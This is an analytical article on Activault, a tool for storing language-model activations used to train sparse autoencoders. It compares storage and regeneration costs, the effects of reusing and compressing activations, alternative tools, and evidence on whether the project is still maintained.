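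Researchers can't collect the best examples for a feature until the SAE has finished learning it. With on-the-fly generation, most of the activations are gone by then, so researchers have to run the language model again. With Activault, they can run only the SAE's encoder over stored activations, find the positions where each feature is strongest, and decode the token ids around them. Labelling features with a million tokens from Llama 3.3 70B would take about 15 megabatches, or 16 GB, which is a small part of a large collection. A fair test should include some megabatches that the SAE didn't train on.

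Labelling is easiest if the user reads the megabatches in their original order. A user who shuffles the activations needs to record each one's file, sequence and position, because a token id alone doesn't identify the surrounding text.

Stored activations aren't enough to measure a feature's effect on the model's output. Delisle and Tan had to run the language model again, removing features one at a time and recording how much worse its predictions became.

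## When storing activations pays, and who uses Activault

Storing activations saves money only if someone uses them again. The language model has to run once either way, so a group that trains one SAE and moves on pays for storage it doesn't need. Tilde Research argues for storage in a table that rates Activault against three alternatives: on-the-fly generation, a cache on local disks, and "naive S3", which presumably means object storage without Activault's large files and background transfers. In condensed form, the ratings are:

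| | On the fly | Local cache | Naive S3 | Activault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Writing and reading | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Efficiency across runs | Very poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Reproducibility | Poor | Good | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Access to input tokens | Requires recomputing | Good | Poor | Saved with the data |
| Sharing | Impossible after training | Terrible | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
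| Storage cost | None | Very expensive | Cheap | Cheap |
| Storage availability | Not needed | Very low | High | High |

Tilde gives no measurements to support these claims. Calling naive S3 "cheap" also ignores request fees. Nebius charges $0.0034 per 1,000 writes. A billion tokens from Llama 3.3 70B fit into about 15,300 megabatches, which cost about five cents to upload. Saving each token's activation as a separate file would cost $3,400 in write fees, about 15 times the monthly charge for storing the data.

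### The claimed saving of four to eight times

Tilde claims that Activault cuts costs by a factor of four to eight but doesn't say what baseline it used, and no published source appears to give one.

The claim may refer to the difference in price between rented disks and object storage. In November 2026, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* listed standard object storage at $0.0147 per GiB per month. Block volumes, which work like disks attached to a rented machine, cost $0.053 to $0.118, depending mainly on how they protect data against hardware failures. That makes disks 3.6 to 8 times as expensive, close to Tilde's range. This reading is more plausible because Tilde did most of its testing on Nebius. But prices may have been different when Tilde wrote the README, and the claim could equally refer to the GPU time that reuse saves.

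The price advantage also depends on the class of object storage. Nebius charges $0.11 per GiB for its Enhanced Throughput class, nearly as much as for its most expensive disks. If the standard class is too slow to supply activations for SAE training, most of the saving disappears. A local cache may also not be "very expensive" for a university that already has spare disks.

### Two decisions from 2024

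*Gemma Scope* had the largest stored collection from this period, with about 20 PiB of activations on disk. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. It could reuse them many times, since it released more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. It also wanted to be able to change the sparsity or retrain an SAE at any time.

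The team expected generating activations on the fly to be the better choice if disk space was limited, if the disks were too slow, or if researchers knew in advance exactly which settings they wanted. In that last case, researchers can train all the SAEs during a single run of the language model.

Few groups could afford to copy this approach. Amazon's S3 storage costs around $20 per terabyte per month, according to *Waiting to Decompress*, a 2026 paper by Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues on the economics of data compression. At that rate, storing 20 PiB would cost about $450,000 a month.

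He and colleagues generated their activations on the fly because they lacked the storage and throughput to save them first. They estimated that saving them would take about 2 TB and a disk speed of at least 500 MB per second. At 8,192 bytes per activation, 2 TB holds about 244 million tokens from one position in Llama 3.1 8B, so a set of that size for each of their 128 positions would have taken about 250 TB. Generating activations on the fly made it possible to train an SAE on this model with a single A100. But they trained two sizes of SAE separately at each position, so they had to generate the same activations again for the second size.

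### A break-even calculation

Storage is cheaper than regeneration when

reruns × cost of one rerun > terabytes × monthly price × months.

A rerun here means generating the same activations again. Most of the numbers come from Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking, which involved 3 billion tokens, 33 TB of activations, and about 60 hours of compute on an eight-GPU node.

Goodfire doesn't name the GPU. If it used H200s, data-centre GPUs that Nebius rents for $5.40 per hour each, a node of eight would cost $43.20 per hour and the whole run about $2,570. Storing the results at $20 per terabyte would cost $660 a month, so one rerun would cost as much as 3.9 months of storage.

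The naive approach Goodfire used for comparison would need up to 1,680 node-hours, or a week on ten nodes. The table also includes Nebius's lowest listed price for preemptible H200s, which Nebius can take back at short notice.

| Method of generation | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of one rerun | Equivalent storage time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive pipeline, on demand | $5.40 | $72,600 | 9 years |
| Goodfire's pipeline, on demand | $5.40 | $2,570 | 3.9 months |
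| Goodfire's pipeline, preemptible | $0.79 | $376 | 17 days |

Almost any chance of reuse would justify keeping the files with the naive pipeline, but with Goodfire's, keeping them is justified only if a second use is likely within a few months. Preemptible machines start at $0.79 and their prices change with demand, but they suit collection fairly well because a job can save its files as it goes and lose little when interrupted.

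These figures partly support the *Gemma Scope* team's estimate. Ten days of storage would cost $217, about a twelfth of the cost of an on-demand rerun. A hundred days would cost $2,170, nearly as much as the rerun. The team used different models and hardware, so its estimate could still have been right for its own project.

The balance also depends on the number of hooks and the size of the model. One forward pass produces activations at every hook, so recording more hooks raises the storage bill much more than the cost of generation. If Goodfire had recorded eight layers of the same size with no slowdown, storage would cost $5,280 a month, and regenerating all eight would cost only as much as about two weeks of storage. Storage is more worthwhile for larger models. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and needs roughly nine times as much computation per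 token, but its activations are only twice as large, so each stored byte saves about four times as much computation.

Egress fees can matter as much as the storage price. AWS doesn't charge for transfers from S3 to machines rented from AWS in the same region, and Nebius has a similar rule. Moving data elsewhere costs $0.015 per GiB on Nebius. At that rate, downloading all 33 TB once costs $461, slightly more than Nebius charges to store it for a month. In May 2026, Amazon's rates for sending data to the internet started at about $0.09 per GB. A complete download at that rate would cost almost $3,000, so even with a volume discount, running the model again could be cheaper.

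### Sharing and reproducibility

Fees like these make Tilde's "guaranteed" rating for sharing too generous. Files in object storage are easier to share than files on a local disk, because anyone with the access key can read them from anywhere. But the bucket's owner normally pays for every download that leaves the region, and the files disappear if the owner stops paying for storage. Ten outside groups each downloading 33 TB from Nebius would cost the owner another $4,610.

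Researchers can often share a trained SAE instead of the activations. An SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B takes up less than 4 GB at 4 bytes per number, while the activations used to train it took up about 110 TB. Both the *Gemma Scope* team and He and colleagues published their trained SAEs, which are enough for studying the features. Stored activations are more useful to people who want to train a different kind of interpreter model and can't easily run the language model themselves.

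Tilde also rates reproducibility as "poor" for on-the-fly generation and "guaranteed" for Activault. These labels overstate the difference. Kipf and colleagues explain that changing the batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and so the model's output. They found that results were repeatable when the batch size, model, tokenizer and the rest of the software stayed the same. A careful researcher can therefore regenerate activations very closely, and perhaps exactly, but saving them avoids the need to control these conditions.

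Saved activations don't guarantee that two SAE training runs will match. The runs also need the same starting weights, training code and order of data. The *Gemma Scope* team had all its activations on disk, but its training jobs ran at different speeds and didn't always use the same batches or the same order. The team accepted this because sharing disk reads between jobs was much more efficient.

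### Reusing a smaller set

The break-even calculation assumes that every SAE needs all 3 billion tokens. The November 2026 experiments by Koriagin and colleagues suggest that smaller SAEs can be trained on far fewer. The main experiment trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using four dictionary sizes (numbers of features), three training budgets of up to 1.28 billion activations, and eight amounts of distinct data for each combination. These amounts ranged from entirely new activations throughout training to a small set repeated 128 times.

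They then looked for the smallest set that gave an explained variance within 0.005 of the best result for the same dictionary size and budget. At the largest budget, the results were:

| Features | Distinct activations needed | Storage | Reduction | Best explained variance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 164 GB | 64× | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 328 GB | 32× | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 655 GB | 16× | 0.703 |
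| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.31 TB | 8× | 0.720 |

If the number of distinct activations needed kept growing in proportion to the number of features, an SAE with a million features would need about 1.3 billion, and repeating activations would save nothing at this budget. Koriagin and colleagues didn't test SAEs that large.

If each activation has an independent probability p of containing a rare feature, a set of U activations will lack that feature altogether with probability (1 − p)^U. For features that are present, repeated activations become less useful with each pass. Koriagin and colleagues describe this with an effective number of activations,

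N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))].

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly they lose value. With R* at 13.7, the single value that best fits all the dictionary sizes, eight passes are worth about 6.5 passes of new data, and 64 passes about 14.6. The fit improves if R* falls as the dictionary grows, by about 31% for each doubling of the number of features, so larger SAEs benefit less from repetition.

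The general pattern also held in two other layers of the same model, in three Qwen3 models, and with two other types of SAE. But with a budget of 640 million activations, an SAE with 32,000 features needed 80 million distinct ones for mathematical text, twice as many as for general web text or Python code. It therefore makes sense for users to run a small test on their own data before copying numbers from the table.

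The savings also depend on how much quality a researcher will give up. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the number of distinct activations required in several cases, and reduced the saving for the largest SAE at the 640-million budget from eightfold to fourfold. For two of the three dictionary sizes tested, automated labelling scores came close to their best only with 160 million distinct activations, more than explained variance required, although the differences were small. The main experiment kept sparsity fixed.

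Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time either. The SAE still has to train on the same total number of activations, counting repeats, so total computation falls by less than storage does. If generating an activation takes as much computation as training on it once, using an eighth as many distinct activations cuts total computation by about 44%.

Storing a small set of activations can pay off within the first run, compared with generating new ones throughout training. If an eightfold reduction also worked for Kimi K2 Thinking, which nobody has tested, generating 375 million activations would cost about $320 and storing them would cost $83 a month. Streaming 3 billion new ones would cost $2,570 for each additional SAE. But researchers could also delete the small set after training and regenerate it later for another $320, so the break-even point for storing it is again about four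 months.

Repetition also weakens the case for object storage in particular. The 20-million set would fit easily on a laptop, and the 160-million set would fit on one ordinary 2 TB drive. At these sizes, a local cache is neither scarce nor "very expensive". Object storage is still useful for large SAEs, many hooks, and groups that train on several machines.

### Compression and other storage formats

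Storing each number less precisely also saves space. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which use features from earlier layers to predict the MLP outputs of later ones. Training one requires activations from every layer of the model, so even small models produce a lot of data.

CLT-Forge can reduce each number to an 8-bit integer, with a separate scale for each layer, and then compress the result with a general-purpose program such as zstd. Draye and colleagues report that this makes the files up to 3.6 times smaller. In their main example, 300 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B, storage fell from about 20 TB to around 4 TB. That is about a fivefold reduction, so at least one of the figures is probably loosely rounded.

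The 8-bit format introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Draye and colleagues still obtained transcoders with an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8, similar to earlier closed-source ones, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of compression. An SAE trained to find rare or weak features might not do as well. Smaller files also download faster and cost less to move out of a region. Tilde doesn't mention compression in the Activault README.

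CLT-Forge can also generate activations on the fly. Draye and colleagues recommend this when disk space is short or researchers are still trying out designs, and recommend storing activations once a project will reuse them. Several workers can build the cache in parallel, so storage becomes the faster choice after fewer reuses.

saev, a tool for training SAEs on vision and language models, takes the opposite approach to precision. As described in OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol*, it keeps every number in 4 bytes and writes files of about 10 GiB to the disks of a supercomputer centre. The documentation cites *Gemma Scope* as another project that chose storage over repeated runs.

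saev names each dataset's directory with a hash, a string calculated from the settings that produced the data. Identical settings always give the same name, and different settings give a different one. This would catch a mistake that Activault's readable run names could hide, such as reusing an old name after changing the model or dataset.

The files also have a fixed layout, so a program can calculate where any activation begins and read only that part. This suits local disks, where jumping to a position is easy. But saev puts all the recorded layers in the same files, so downloading a single layer is harder than with Activault.

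### Adoption and maintenance

There is little public evidence that people outside Tilde use Activault. A copy of the repository page from 6 January 2026 shows eight commits, which is few for software meant to handle petabytes. The copy doesn't show the number of stars or forks, which would be a rough sign of interest, and no reliable count of open issues is available. In the README, Tilde Research answers complaints about missing vision-model support, missing activations and incompatible storage services by inviting users to contribute improvements.

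Searches up to December 2026 found no paper or public dataset that names Activault. Koriagin and colleagues, who write about activation storage, don't cite it, and Goodfire built its own system. Activault may still have users, since researchers don't always name the software that moved their data, and a company or laboratory could use it privately.

Tilde itself seems to have moved on to other work. In May 2026, Distill Intelligence listed the company's announcements without mentioning Activault. The list included a study of sparse attention, in which a model uses only some of the earlier tokens, and MoMoE, software for models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

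The tools at the top of Tilde Research's GitHub page in June 2026 were for attention and reinforcement learning, which also suggests that its focus has moved away from Activault. Others are free to maintain Activault, but a group planning to collect activations at large scale may have to fix problems itself.
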